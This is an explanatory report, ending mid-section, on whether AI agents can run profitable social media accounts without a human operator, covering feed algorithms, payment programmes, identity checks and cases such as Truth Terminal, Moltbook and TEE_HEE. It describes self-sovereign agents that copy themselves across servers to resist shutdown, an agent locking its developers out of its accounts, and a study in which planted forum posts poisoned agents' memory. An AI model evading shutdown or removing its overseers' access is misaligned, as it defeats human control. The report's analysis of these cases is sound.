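# AI agents that run money-earning social media accounts without a human operator

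## Background: feeds, payment programmes and AI agents

An agent-run account is a social media account on which an AI agent decides what to post and posts it. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) that uses tools and memory to take a series of actions towards a goal. Like any other account, an agent-run account can earn money from a platform's advertising income, sponsors or its own audience. Its operator is the person or company that starts the agent, can change or stop it, and usually holds the account. Whether an account can make a profit without an operator depends on how platforms distribute attention and money, and on how much of the work the agent can do.

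### Recommendation feeds

A feed is the stream of posts that a user sees on opening a social media app. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes three kinds of feed. A subscription feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows. A network feed also shows posts that those accounts reshare, so a post can reach people who don't follow its author. In an algorithmic feed, software picks posts from anyone on the platform, choosing those the user seems most likely to engage with, and follower numbers hardly matter. Platforms mix these designs, but over two decades they have come to rely less on subscriptions and more on algorithms. TikTok's main feed, For You, relies on algorithms the most.

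TikTok breaks its recommendation process into five steps. The system collects a large pool of videos that have passed moderation. It estimates how likely the user is to like, share, comment on, skip or finish each video, then combines these estimates into a score. It sorts the videos by score, then replaces some that are too similar to their neighbours, such as those with the same soundtrack. Other rules apply during the process, including one that guarantees some videos from the user's region.

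The score is typically a weighted sum. Facebook's version from 2018, as Narayanan pieces it together from public descriptions and leaked documents, looked roughly like this:

score = (w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(reshare) + …) × affinity

Each P is the predicted probability that the user will take the action in brackets. Each w is a weight that Facebook's staff set by hand, and affinity measures how close the user is to the poster. Without the affinity term, the feed ranks videos from strangers and friends by predicted engagement alone.

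Platforms have no record of how users respond to a new post, so they test it on a sample of users. According to Instagram's *Helping creators of all sizes break through* (2025), the platform shows a reel, or short video, to a small group of non-followers who seem likely to enjoy it, then shows the best performers to a slightly wider group, and repeats. In an interview covered in ETCentric's *YouTube Unravels Shorts, Demystifying Discovery Algorithm* (2023), Todd Sherman, then product lead for YouTube's short-video service, spoke of a "seed audience", after which traffic may climb or taper off. Instagram used to rank recommended reels mainly by how an account's own followers reacted, and its *Helping Creators Find New Audiences* acknowledges that the largest accounts often got the most reach as a result. The code that X published in January 2026 combines posts from followed accounts with posts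 that machine learning finds elsewhere on the platform, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*.

An account that starts with no followers can reach millions of people. Instagram's promotional example is @pov_husband, a home-cooking account that opened in April 2024 and had over 2 million followers and 1.2 billion views within a year. But companies choose such examples because they are exceptional, and posts usually get few views. *#TulsaFlop* (2020) examined 80,682 TikTok videos and found that 86% had 1,000 plays or fewer and 37% had 100 or fewer.

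It is less clear how much followers still help. TikTok (2023) states that neither follower count nor earlier hits are direct factors in its recommendations, but that accounts with more followers are likely to get more views. In the *#TulsaFlop* data, plays had a correlation of 0.48 with follower count, 0.58 with comments and 0.86 with likes (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). This comparison makes engagement look somewhat more important to reach than it is, since people can only like a video after it has reached them. *Slapping Cats, Bopping Heads, and Oreo Shakes* (2021) instead found that follower count was the most reliable indicator that a TikTok video would go viral, and that creators with over 10,000 followers had a better chance. The findings are compatible if followers provide a larger first audience and the feed determines how much further a video spreads. Both data sets are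 old, but Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, still describe a post's reach there as only loosely tied to its author's follower count.

Even a successful account gets most of its views from a few posts. Narayanan cites research from 2022 in which the top 20% of a TikTok account's videos got 76% of its views, and its most popular video had on average 64 times the views of its median one. On YouTube the figures were 73% and 40 times. Since nobody can reliably predict which posts will be hits, anyone who can make posts cheaply has a reason to make a lot of them. But posting more may not help. Instagram advises creators to post regularly, while YouTube reports no correlation between growth in views and the time between uploads, and Sherman warned that a stream of low-quality clips can count against a channel.

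Facebook shows users fewer posts from strangers. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) puts recommended posts from unconnected accounts at 36.6% of US Feed views in the second quarter of 2026, down from 39.0% in the first. About half of all views went to posts from friends, groups and accounts that people follow. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said in the *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that more than half of recommended content on Instagram's Feed is now less than a day old, over twice the share a year earlier. That favours accounts that can respond to the day's news at any hour.

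### How an account earns

| Income source | Who pays | What the payment is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment programme | The platform | Views, usually those that carry advertising |
| Sponsorship | A company | A post that promotes its product |
| Affiliate links | A seller | Commission on sales through the account's link or code |
| Own products | Customers | Courses, downloads, merchandise |
| Subscriptions | Followers | A regular fee for membership or extra posts |
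| Tips | Viewers | A one-off gift, often during a live broadcast |

A payment programme, often called a creator fund, is a platform's scheme for paying account holders from advertising or subscription income. Accounts must meet entry conditions, such as a minimum audience. Once admitted, an account can earn money without anyone negotiating with sponsors or shipping goods, so these programmes are the obvious source of income for an account run by software. Affiliate links also need little negotiation, but they depend on people leaving the app to buy something, and on Facebook 98.9% of US Feed views in the second quarter of 2026 went to posts without an outside link.

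The payout rate is what a programme pays per 1,000 views that count under its rules. If a video gets 1 million views, 600,000 of them count, and the rate is 50 cents (an invented figure), the programme pays $300. Creators more often quote revenue per mille (RPM), which Search Engine Journal defines for YouTube as total revenue divided by total views, times 1,000. YouTube's RPM includes memberships and tips as well as advertising, after the platform's cut, according to vidIQ's *RPM on YouTube*. If the channel in the example also earns $100 from memberships, its RPM is 40 cents, lower than the payout rate even though the channel has earned more. RPM can also fall while views rise, if the extra views carry no advertising. CPM is what an advertiser pays for 1,000 showings of an ad, according to YouTube's *Understand ad revenue analytics*, so an account with a high CPM may still earn little.

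Demonetisation means excluding an account or a post from payment while leaving it online. It does not necessarily reduce the account's views. YouTube says its recommendation system has no information about which videos earn money, although violent or graphic material may lose both its advertising and some of its recommendations. A demonetised account can therefore still gain followers and sell things to them.

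### What an AI agent does

A language model on its own takes in text, produces text, and then stops. A developer turns it into an agent by adding ordinary software that stores notes, runs any tools requested in the model's output, and calls the model again with the results.

For an imaginary account that posts short videos about lighthouses, a timer starts the cycle at seven in the morning. The software sends the model its standing instructions, notes from earlier cycles, and the latest statistics on views, viewing time and comments for recent posts. The model's reply may include a request to use a tool, such as a web search for lighthouses in the news. The software runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. After a few rounds, the model settles on a topic, perhaps a lighthouse that a storm damaged overnight. It writes a script and a caption and sends a description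 to a video generator. It may inspect the result and request a second attempt.

The agent then publishes the post through the platform's programming interface or by using a web browser much as a person would. It records what it posted and why, and the software waits for the timer to start the next run. The following morning, the agent receives the new statistics along with that note, and the cycle repeats.

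In a simple design like this one, the model itself doesn't change from day to day. The agent keeps what it has learned about its audience in its notes, which can easily be wrong. If one video in fifty does 64 times as well as the median, the agent may credit the topic, music or posting time when the cause was luck. Trained researchers can misread view counts too. Ibrahim and Girmay recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour to find out whether TikTok suppresses one side of an argument. The gap between the sides looked overwhelming when they treated all 556,946 readings as independent evidence, but it disappeared when they compared account with account. An agent makes the same mistake if it rereads the same dozen posts every morning and counts each reading as new evidence.

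The operator of the lighthouse account might approve every video or never look at one. Either way, the operator usually opens the account, pays for the model and receives the income.

A scheduling tool publishes what a person has prepared at the time that person has chosen, whereas an agent chooses both the post and the time. *What is a social media AI agent?* (Rodrigue, 2026) gives the example of a post scheduled for every Tuesday at 10 a.m. Rodrigue writes for Hootsuite, which sells both kinds of product, and concedes that the distinction is becoming less clear. Hootsuite's scheduler, for example, now works with an agent that can draft posts around current trends. Many uses of agents fall well short of running an account. Carson Celio, a content strategist whom Rodrigue interviewed, has an agent collect trends every couple of weeks and then reworks the ideas herself to suit each client.

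A social bot is an account that software operates wholly or in part. For most of the social bot's history, that software was a fixed script. It might follow everyone who used a certain hashtag, or answer a certain word with a stock sentence. The programmer had to foresee each case. An AI agent gets a goal and works out the steps, so the same instructions can lead to quite different posts on different days.

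### From scripted bots to agents

In the 2000s, marketing firms used bots on MySpace to make their clients' pages look busy. Twitter made automation easy by giving outside programs access to its functions. Some bots harmlessly posted disaster warnings, while others liked, followed and reposted on command. Much of the money came from selling fake likes and followers to customers who hoped to impress real people. People wrote the scripts and collected the payments, and the bots rarely produced content for an audience.

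Image generators became widely available from 2022, and video generators followed, so one person could fill many automated accounts with pictures or clips at very little cost. Feeds were moving away from follower lists at the same time, so a new account no longer needed years to build an audience. A person typically still picked the theme, wrote the prompts, loaded the scheduler and collected the earnings. AI-generated text spread too. Hutchinson (2026), in *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?*, reports a 2026 estimate by Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI writing, that 41% of long-form posts on LinkedIn showed signs of AI generation. The estimate depends on the detector's accuracy, and it doesn't show how many of those posts came from a person who asked for a draft, edited it lightly and published it.

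The AI agents of 2026 can do the choosing as well. The leading models can write in the style they are told to use, interpret pictures, direct image and video generators, and carry out long tasks in a browser. Companies now sell these abilities to ordinary businesses. On its July 2026 results call, Meta reported that more than a million businesses a week were using its agents to talk to customers or complete sales. These businesses hold their own accounts and keep the proceeds. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also promised personal agents that work around the clock and, over time, a service that would help people start and run an entire business on Meta's platforms. He expects Meta's own image and video models to add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to what friends and creators post. If that happens, agent-run accounts will compete with Meta for views on its own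 feeds.

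## What counts as having no human operator

"No human operator" can only mean that nobody is in charge of the account after the agent starts, because a person always writes the agent's first instructions and pays for its first model calls. Being in charge involves several powers that different people can hold, so it helps to ask who decides the content, who holds the passwords, who receives the money, and who can stop the agent.

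### Four questions

A person who approves posts or picks the best of several drafts decides the content, even if a model wrote every word. An operator can also influence posts much earlier, because an agent that works from stored notes and instructions carries its operator's choices into posts the operator never sees. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), a study of how people keep their agents' output fresh, one agent wrote that its way of speaking came from months of dialogue with its owner, and added, "I couldn't reproduce it autonomously without him". However, a language model's account of its own history is poor evidence.

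Whoever holds the account's passwords can post in its name, delete the agent's posts, or lock the agent out, and is normally the operator. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes an agent's authority inside a person's account as derivative, meaning that the agent acts for the account holder and within the holder's permission.

Income goes to a bank account or a crypto wallet, which is software that holds the secret keys to cryptocurrency. An agent with its own wallet can pay bills without a person approving each one, so some developers call it autonomous. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists that view as a misconception, because the operator may still be able to shut down the model or the server.

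The platform can close the account and the model's provider can cut off access, but neither company is the agent's operator, because neither started the agent or directs it. If the power to stop an agent were enough to make a company its operator, every account on a commercial platform would have one.

The answers give four degrees of autonomy:

| Degree | Who decides the content | Who holds the passwords | Who receives the money | Who can stop the agent |
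| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assisted | A person, by choosing or approving posts | The operator | The operator | The operator |
| Agent-run with an operator | The agent | The operator | The operator | The operator |
| Agent-held | The agent | The agent alone | The agent's wallet, at least in part | Whoever controls the server |
| No operator | The agent | The agent alone | The agent's wallet | No one person |

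Which rows of the table count as having no human operator depends on the reader's purpose. For someone who wants an income without the work, the second row is enough, since they can keep the passwords and the proceeds without ever looking at a post. For someone worried that nobody could switch the agent off, only the bottom row counts. Outsiders usually can't tell the rows apart, because the public record is the same whether the operator never intervenes or is unable to.

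### Accounts with people behind them

Aitana López is an AI-generated character with 391,000 Instagram followers, presented as a 26-year-old from Barcelona who likes fitness and gaming. The Clueless, a creative agency, invented the character after its founder, Rubén Cruz, noticed that problems with human influencers and models kept disrupting clients' campaigns. The agency wanted a model that was always available and fully under its control. A dedicated team manages everything the character does, and the account reportedly earns the agency thousands of euros a month from brand deals and fan subscriptions on Fanvue. Because people run the account, López belongs in the top row of the table.

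Truth Terminal is harder to classify. Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand, made it by fine-tuning an open language model on about 500 megabytes of text, and its posts on X attracted a following among cryptocurrency traders. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October, traders created a token called GOAT in response to its posts, and the tokens allocated to Truth Terminal became worth over a million dollars. Press and podcasts called it the first AI millionaire, while the newsletter brainwormsusa describes it as an art project funded by crypto donations.

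By his own account, Ayrey does a good deal of the work. He said in International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* that the bot's tweets are "its own", but that he filters them before posting. In CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, which introduces him as the "human operator", he explains that the model produces several continuations of a text and he follows the ones that seem most novel. If a model writes twenty posts and a person publishes the funniest, that person is partly responsible for the account's humor.

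Nous Research, an AI company, adds that somebody had to copy the model's replies into X by hand, and that Ayrey also had access to the account and to the private key of its wallet. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore overstates Truth Terminal's independence when it describes it as an autonomous chatbot that manages its own social media account and wallet. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a study of crypto investment agents, found no public wallet address that outsiders could use to check Truth Terminal's reported trades. Even for the four projects that did publish addresses, the researchers couldn't establish whether the software or a person had signed the transactions.

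A third case is the label "Agentic AI Account", which sounds like a finding about autonomy. AI Forensics, an organisation that investigates platforms, coined it for accounts that partly or fully automate their production of AI content. For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) collected the top 30 search results for hashtags such as #history and #pope on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland. Two people independently judged whether each post contained AI imagery. The team then classed the account behind an AI post as agentic if its latest ten posts consisted entirely of AI imagery. By this rule, Agentic AI Accounts had posted 121 of the 140 different AI videos found on TikTok.

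The ten-post rule measures an account's output. A hobbyist who spends every evening typing prompts into a video generator meets it, while an agent that illustrates its scripts with stock photographs may not. The team's "hybrid" accounts, which mix AI images with stock and found footage, are hard to fit to the rule for the same reason. Stanusch and colleagues refer to the "users behind" the accounts and describe full automation only as a prediction. When one account switched from crime stories to weight-loss advertisements, they suggested that its owner might have found the advertisements more profitable. The 121 videos show that specialised accounts produce most of the AI video in these search results. Most of those accounts could belong in either the first or second row of the table, and the data aren't enough to determine which.

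### Moltbook and the timing of posts

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026 to AI agents only. Within days its agents seemed to have founded a religion, Crustafarianism, and written manifestos against humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) set out to measure how much of this came from people prompting their agents.

Li's method depends on a feature of OpenClaw, the open-source framework that connected agents to the forum. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a timer, which for Moltbook ran at intervals of four hours or more. The agent reads the forum, decides whether to post, and goes dormant again. Its owner can also tell it to post at any moment. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals and that human prompting would break the rhythm. For every agent with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation:

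coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An agent whose gaps between posts average four hours, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. The data covered 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents over fourteen days. Of those agents, 9,838 had posted often enough to get a score.

| Score | Li's interpretation | Agents | Share of scored agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
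| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

Li had no sample of agents whose true status was known, so the paper uses an outage to validate the scores. In early February a security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, and the restart reset every agent's login. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall. Li takes this to mean that people who were actively prompting their agents noticed the outage and reconnected them first. Elsewhere, however, Li contradicts this explanation. The share of agents with regular timing jumped to 47.9% in the days after the restart, and Li attributes this to those agents coming back before the human-prompted ones because they needed no manual reconnection.

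Li's arithmetic is also a problem, because the stated procedure discards gaps of under a second but doesn't mention removing the outage. An agent that posts exactly every four hours but is offline for those 44 hours, giving it twenty gaps of four hours and one of 44, would score 1.44. That would put it among the human-influenced agents even if nobody ever prompted a post. Agents that were active before the outage and returned straight after it are the most likely to have such a gap, so the 87.7% may largely be an artefact. Skipping some posts raises the score too. An agent that wakes on schedule but posts at random on half of its wake-ups will score about 0.7, in the unclear band.

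Some agents that post regularly may also be prompted by a person, since an owner can schedule prompts at regular intervals. On balance, 15.3% is probably too low an estimate of the share of agents posting unprompted. Over 7–10 February, well away from the outage, 39.3% of scored agents appeared to post regularly, although Li warns that short windows make agents look more regular than they are.

Li also identified the first agent to post on each of six themes that had made headlines. Talk of consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all began with irregular agents. The first anti-human post came from an agent in the unclear band, and such posts fell from 0.43% of the total before the breach to 0.06% after the restart. The other two originators had no usable score. One theme, agents' talk of "my human", echoed topics that Moltbook itself suggested. None of the six themes began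 with a clearly regular agent, but this is weak evidence of human prompting. If only 15% of agents are regular, four originators drawn at random would all be irregular or unclear about half the time. Li's remark that the first consciousness post was too sophisticated for an unprompted agent is even weaker evidence, since language models write fluent essays on consciousness whenever the subject comes up.

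The better evidence about Moltbook concerns who controlled the agents. Every agent on the forum had an owner who could disconnect it. Li cites the security firm Wiz, whose researchers found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and the news site 404 Media, which reported that Moltbook's exposed database let people post as any agent for a time. Someone was also in charge of four accounts whose comments no person was typing. Li attributes these accounts to a single controller. They left 131,399 comments, about a third of all comments in the first part of the study, and when more than one of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds.

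Agents built as experiments in independence face the same difficulty. *OpenLife* (2026) follows six agents that post publicly on X and produce essays, music and animations that nobody directly assigned. One agent has sold a book. A central concern among the agents was how to tell a truly autonomous agent from a person who prompts a model by hand and passes off the output as an agent's.

### Proving that only the agent has the password

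Nous Research, with collaborators from Teleport and Flashbots, tried to settle part of the question with hardware. Their agent, TEE_HEE, posts on X every 30 minutes and can send and receive the cryptocurrency ether. It runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or alter while the program is running. The handover works as follows:

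1. The developers give the sealed program the login for an email account. The program checks that the account has no recovery options, then replaces the password with one that it generates itself.
2. The program logs in to X through a browser and changes that password too. It links the X account to the email address from the first step, and removes any phone number, connected apps and open sessions, so the developers can't get back in.
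3. It obtains an access token from X, which lets the agent post without using the browser.
4. The chip issues a signed certificate, known as an attestation. This contains the account's username and a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the software. Anyone can compute the hash of the published code and compare the two.

The wallet is simpler, because the program generates the private key inside the chip and never sends it out.

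A valid attestation is good evidence that the developers didn't have the password when the chip issued it. TEE_HEE's guarantee lasted only seven days after launch, because the program then prints the credentials to a log so that the developers can recover the account. The developers could also shut down the machine at any time. The language model runs elsewhere, through OpenRouter, a service that Nous Research acknowledges it has to trust. Anyone able to tamper with the model's replies there could choose TEE_HEE's posts without the password.

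Even a permanently sealed program could hold its own password and still publish whatever a person sends it. It would pass the same kind of hardware check, and only someone who inspected the code would notice. The chip also can't control X, which keeps the account on its own servers and can suspend it. Nous Research concludes that an agent without such a certificate is "just a sophisticated puppet", but this goes too far, because an agent may be running unattended without being able to prove it.

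TEE_HEE was a demonstration, but others use this technology to make money. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024 whose agents hold their own wallets and social media accounts, issue crypto tokens to pay their running costs, and produce successor agents. These agents belong in the third row of the table. But their money comes from token buyers, so they don't show that posting to an audience can pay for itself through advertising or sponsorship.

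### The self-sovereign agent

Qu and colleagues give the fullest description of an agent with no operator. They define a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending resources, and that plans and acts online without needing continued human participation. Such an agent works without real-time oversight, earns and manages enough money to do without a sponsor, and changes its methods when conditions change. It can also move or copy itself between computers, so no single party can easily shut it down.

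They arrange the route there in four levels. A Level 1 agent can carry out long tasks, but a sponsor provides its accounts, computing power and money, and can end it by revoking them. At Level 2 the agent controls its own funds and covers its own costs:

expected revenue ≥ model use + outside tools + servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

Both sides refer to the same period, such as a week. The agent still depends on one host or account, and whoever closes it stops the agent, however much money it has. At Level 3, the agent can rent new servers and copy itself onto them, and it survives if new copies start faster than anyone can take old ones down. A Level 4 agent can also rewrite its own strategies and code, test the changes and undo the bad ones. Qu and colleagues call only Level 4 agents fully self-sovereign, and they say none exists yet.

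The cost of meeting this condition is easy to underestimate. An early OpenLife agent woke every five minutes, and each forced waking at night cost a few cents. The agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep.

The revenue side of the inequality is an average, which creates a different risk. Viewing figures for TikTok and YouTube suggest that a few hits bring in most of an account's views, so an agent could satisfy the inequality over a year and still run out of money before its next hit. Qu and colleagues allow for reserves, and argue that an agent needn't be profitable all the time or at every kind of work. A sponsored agent can cover a shortfall with its owner's credit card, but an agent without a sponsor needs somebody to provide savings at the start.

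Copying itself protects an agent less on social media than elsewhere. Ten copies of an agent on ten servers are hard to shut down, but if they all post to one TikTok account, TikTok can end the business by closing it. The agent could open another account and might find viewers again quickly, because recommendation feeds show posts from strangers, but it would still have to requalify for a payment programme. Qu and colleagues suggest that developers will want self-sovereign agents because independence protects against suspensions and policy changes. This is plausible for an agent that trades cryptocurrency or sells code to many customers, but much less plausible for one whose audience is all on one platform.

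An agent also has trouble opening a bank account because it has no legal identity of its own, so Qu and colleagues expect it to rely on cryptocurrency. They describe three ways to divide the proceeds. Each copy of the agent may keep its own wallet, all copies may share one that the developer sets up, or each may keep what it needs and pass part of the surplus to the developer as a kind of tax. They expect the arrangements that pay developers to appear first. Under the tax arrangement, a person could collect an income from an agent that they can't direct or stop, so whoever receives the money isn't necessarily an operator.

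An account without a human operator is viable only if the agent can do the work, can hold an account and receive payment, earns more than it spends, and keeps the account long enough to recover its starting costs. An owner who keeps the passwords can hold the account and receive payment for the agent, so an agent-run account with a passive owner is much easier to achieve. The other three conditions apply either way, and they interact. As an invented example, suppose an agent spends $200 before its first payment and then earns $5 a day against costs of $3. It needs 100 days of payments to break even. If the platform removes the account after 60, the agent has lost $80.

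## The tasks of running an account, and which still need a person

Agents can now do most of the daily work on a social media account, with uneven results. The steps that still need a person mostly happen once, when a platform or payment service checks who it is paying. An owner can complete the main check in about ten minutes, but an agent without an owner can't pass it honestly.

### Opening the account

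A new YouTube channel can publish and gather an audience for months before anyone has to show ID. According to Google's *Learn about feature access for YouTube Creators*, standard features come with the channel, intermediate ones require a phone number, and advanced ones require an ID, a verification video or enough channel history. Most active channels already have enough history, according to Google's *Get access to intermediate and advanced features*.

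TikTok sets more conditions on account holders. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) for the United States form a contract with "you". Users must be at least 13, or 14 in Florida, unless they use a separate children's version, and anyone who accepts the terms for a business must have the right to do so. Holders must give accurate details, keep the password confidential, and not transfer the account to "anyone else" without permission. The rules on accounts don't provide for software as the holder. The clause on bots covers data extraction, so it doesn't by itself rule out posting with an agent. Developers who gave an agent sole control of a TikTok account, as Nous Research did with TEE_HEE on X, would probably break the rule on transfers, though it is debatable whether a program counts as "anyone else".

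There is little evidence of agents opening accounts unaided, and even TEE_HEE got its accounts from its developers. Meta's *Developer Policies* require developers whose software uses Meta's programming interface to manage that software from an authentic account.

### Making and publishing posts

Some of the best evidence on this part of the work comes from advertising. *I Let Claude Code Autonomously Run Ads for a Month* describes how Liapakis gave an agent $1,500 and control of a Meta advertising account in January 2026. The agent was to find subscribers for a marketing newsletter, ideally for under $2.50 each. Liapakis held the account, wrote the rules and paid by credit card.

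Liapakis spent about two minutes each morning typing one command. The agent read its own logs, fetched the latest figures, decided which ads to run or pause, made new images and published them. Over 31 days it tried about 50 ads in eight formats, including whiteboard sketches and fake magazine covers. It spent $1,493 and brought in 243 sign-ups, at $6.14 each. Liapakis thinks a new employee with these results would probably keep the job, but nobody ran the same campaign by hand for comparison. The experiment shows that an agent can keep up a daily routine for a month and build on its own notes.

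Liapakis chose the newsletter and the audience, and the agent chose the formats and wording. The agent settled early on crude whiteboard and notebook drawings, which did better than anything polished, and stayed with them. Liapakis attributes this caution to having told the agent that the experiment would end after 30 days. That may be right, but one run can't confirm it. Staying with a format that had produced sign-ups at $1.29 each was also sensible on a small budget.

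An advertiser pays Meta to show its posts, whereas an account that earns its money from a payment programme has to attract views without paying for them. Even with a budget, many of the agent's ads were never shown, including four of the five in one batch.

Text is the easiest material to produce in bulk. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, about ten cents a post. Video takes more steps, but even a fixed script can carry them out. AIQuickHit's *Terms of Service* (2025) describe a hobbyist's program that collects product data from the website Product Hunt, turns it into a 60-second video with a synthetic voice, and posts the result each day to its owner's TikTok account through the official interface. Software can publish a video every day, but making one that people finish watching is much harder, and the terms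 give no viewing figures for this program.

### Answering comments and reading the statistics

Businesses on Meta's platforms already use agents to talk to large numbers of customers. A public comment section is harder to handle because the agent has to read whatever strangers write, and it may save some of that in its notes.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, tested how much this matters by planting false claims about software security, finance and academic references in a private copy of Moltbook. The posts contained no hidden commands. Agents running on OpenClaw read them during scheduled wake-ups and later handled related requests from a user. The posts misled the agents up to 61% of the time, and the appearance of wide agreement was the strongest influence. Agents saved false claims to their long-term notes at rates of up to 91%, and the influence on later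 sessions reached up to 76%. The tests used a version of OpenClaw from January 2026. A few dozen commenters who complain about a format might therefore persuade an agent to drop it, even while the format's view counts are rising.

Agents can fetch statistics easily, but they make mistakes in deciding which ones matter. From the first day, Liapakis's agent could have looked up who was signing up, but the check didn't happen until day 16. Many of the new subscribers turned out to be cleaning companies and recruitment agencies with no use for the newsletter. Liapakis is inconsistent about who noticed, writing at one point that the agent hadn't bothered to check until then and at another that "I forced the issue". On day 20 the cost per sign-up seemed to fall to $2.26, but Meta had credited sign-ups to the wrong day or ad. The agent then adopted a sensible new rule of relying on seven-day averages.

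The worst drop followed a human decision. After 21 days, Liapakis made the sign-up form accept only work email addresses. The cost per sign-up rose above $50, and the account never fully recovered, even after Liapakis reversed the change. The agent alone might therefore have done better than the final figure of $6.14, at least by the measure it was pursuing.

### Joining a payment programme and receiving money

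Admission depends first on audience size. YouTube requires 1,000 subscribers, plus either 4,000 hours of viewing in a year or 10 million views of short videos in 90 days, according to Google's *YouTube Partner Program overview & eligibility*. TikTok (2024) asks for 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the last 30 days, and a 2026 guide from Toptal, a freelance marketplace, lists the same thresholds. An agent could reach these numbers without help and could probably fill in the application. On YouTube, automated systems and human reviewers then examine the whole channel, which typically takes about a month. After a first rejection, the channel can reapply after 30 days.

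Age and residence are the first conditions that an agent can't meet through more work, because software has no age in the sense these rules intend and doesn't live anywhere. TikTok's programme is for adults. YouTube also lets younger creators earn advertising income if a guardian over 18 can handle the payments, according to Google's *How to earn money on YouTube*. Meta's *In-stream ads*, an older page on one Facebook programme, sets a minimum age of 18 and requires residence in an eligible country.

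Identity checks come later, usually once there is money to collect. YouTube pays through a version of AdSense, Google's payment service for people who carry its advertising. Holders typically have to prove their identity once their AdSense account has earned $10, according to Google's *Use online verification to verify your identity in AdSense*. Where the online check is available, the holder photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card and completes a face scan. Other holders submit ID and wait for a letter containing a six-digit code. The letter usually takes three to four weeks to arrive, according to Google's *Verify your address with a PIN in AdSense for YouTube*. The channel loses its advertising income if the holder enters the code wrongly three times or fails to verify the address within four months.

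Every creator who earns money on YouTube must also submit tax information. Google's *How to get paid on YouTube* warns that the company may otherwise have to deduct up to 24% of worldwide earnings. Once a creator's balance passes a threshold, Google pays by bank transfer, cheque or a service such as Hyperwallet, depending on the country.

People with valid documents can still fail these checks. PPC Land's *YouTube froze a guitar channel's ad revenue because a letter never arrived* describes how Bernth moved from Vienna to Los Angeles and had to verify the new address by post. The letter didn't come, uploading a passport didn't help, and the advertisements stopped.

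TikTok asks for proof of identity and payment details after it accepts an account into its Creator Rewards Program, according to OneStream Live's *What is the TikTok Creator Rewards Program?*. It has a similar procedure for TikTok One, its marketplace for sponsored work, where an unreadable ID or a mismatched address can delay a payee (TikTok, 2026). The information TikTok collects from paid creators includes government ID, bank details, legal name and date of birth.

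On Meta's platforms, the account's administrator must provide legal information and accept each programme's terms, according to What To Fix's *What it Means for an Account to be in Meta's Partner-Publisher List*. An older Meta help page states that earnings go to the bank or PayPal account linked to the payout account. Meta's *New tips to help you earn on Facebook Content Monetization* explains that Facebook pauses the earnings until someone finishes setting up that payout account.

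The legal and financial steps are the hardest for an agent because they require a legal person. A better model may write better captions, but it still won't have a passport, a tax record or a postal address. A willing owner can complete these steps by submitting a few documents. Some of the steps recur. For example, YouTube's partners must accept updated terms by 31 January 2027 to keep all their sources of income. An agent with a browser could click the button, but whether its click binds anyone is a legal question.

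The checks establish who receives the money, but the person named on the documents may not be the one running the account. Indicator's *TikTok's rewards program has incentivized a thriving marketplace for US accounts* reports on people in Brazil who trade American TikTok accounts, along with the identity and tax documents needed to collect the earnings. These accounts rely heavily on AI content. Buyers can generate videos cheaply at home, so they are paying for an identity in a country where views earn more.

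### Paying for models and hosting

Spending money is easier for an agent than receiving it from a platform. A crypto wallet doesn't require a verified identity. Qu and colleagues name two services, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, that sell access to language models for cryptocurrency, and some cloud hosts also accept cryptocurrency. New payment frameworks, such as Google's AP2, may let software authorise purchases without a person approving each one.

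However, an agent that earns its income from a payment programme receives it in a bank or PayPal account, while its bills are in cryptocurrency. Somebody has to convert one into the other, and exchanges commonly ask for identification too. An owner can avoid the conversion by paying the bills with a credit card. Agents funded by crypto tips or token sales, like those of Spore.fun, also avoid it, but they give up the advertising income that makes a large audience valuable.

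### Agents that hire people

An agent that can't do a task may be able to pay a person to do it. On RentAHuman.ai, a website that opened in February 2026, agents post tasks, people apply, and the site holds the payment until the work is complete. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers all 303 tasks publicly visible there on 20 February. Two people independently judged whether each task posed a security risk, and they agreed closely.

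Posters submitted 204 of the 303 tasks through the ordinary website. The other 99 came through software, 52 through the site's programming interface and 47 through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Median pay was $25 per worker. One task could recruit hundreds of people, so the tasks offered 12,049 places.

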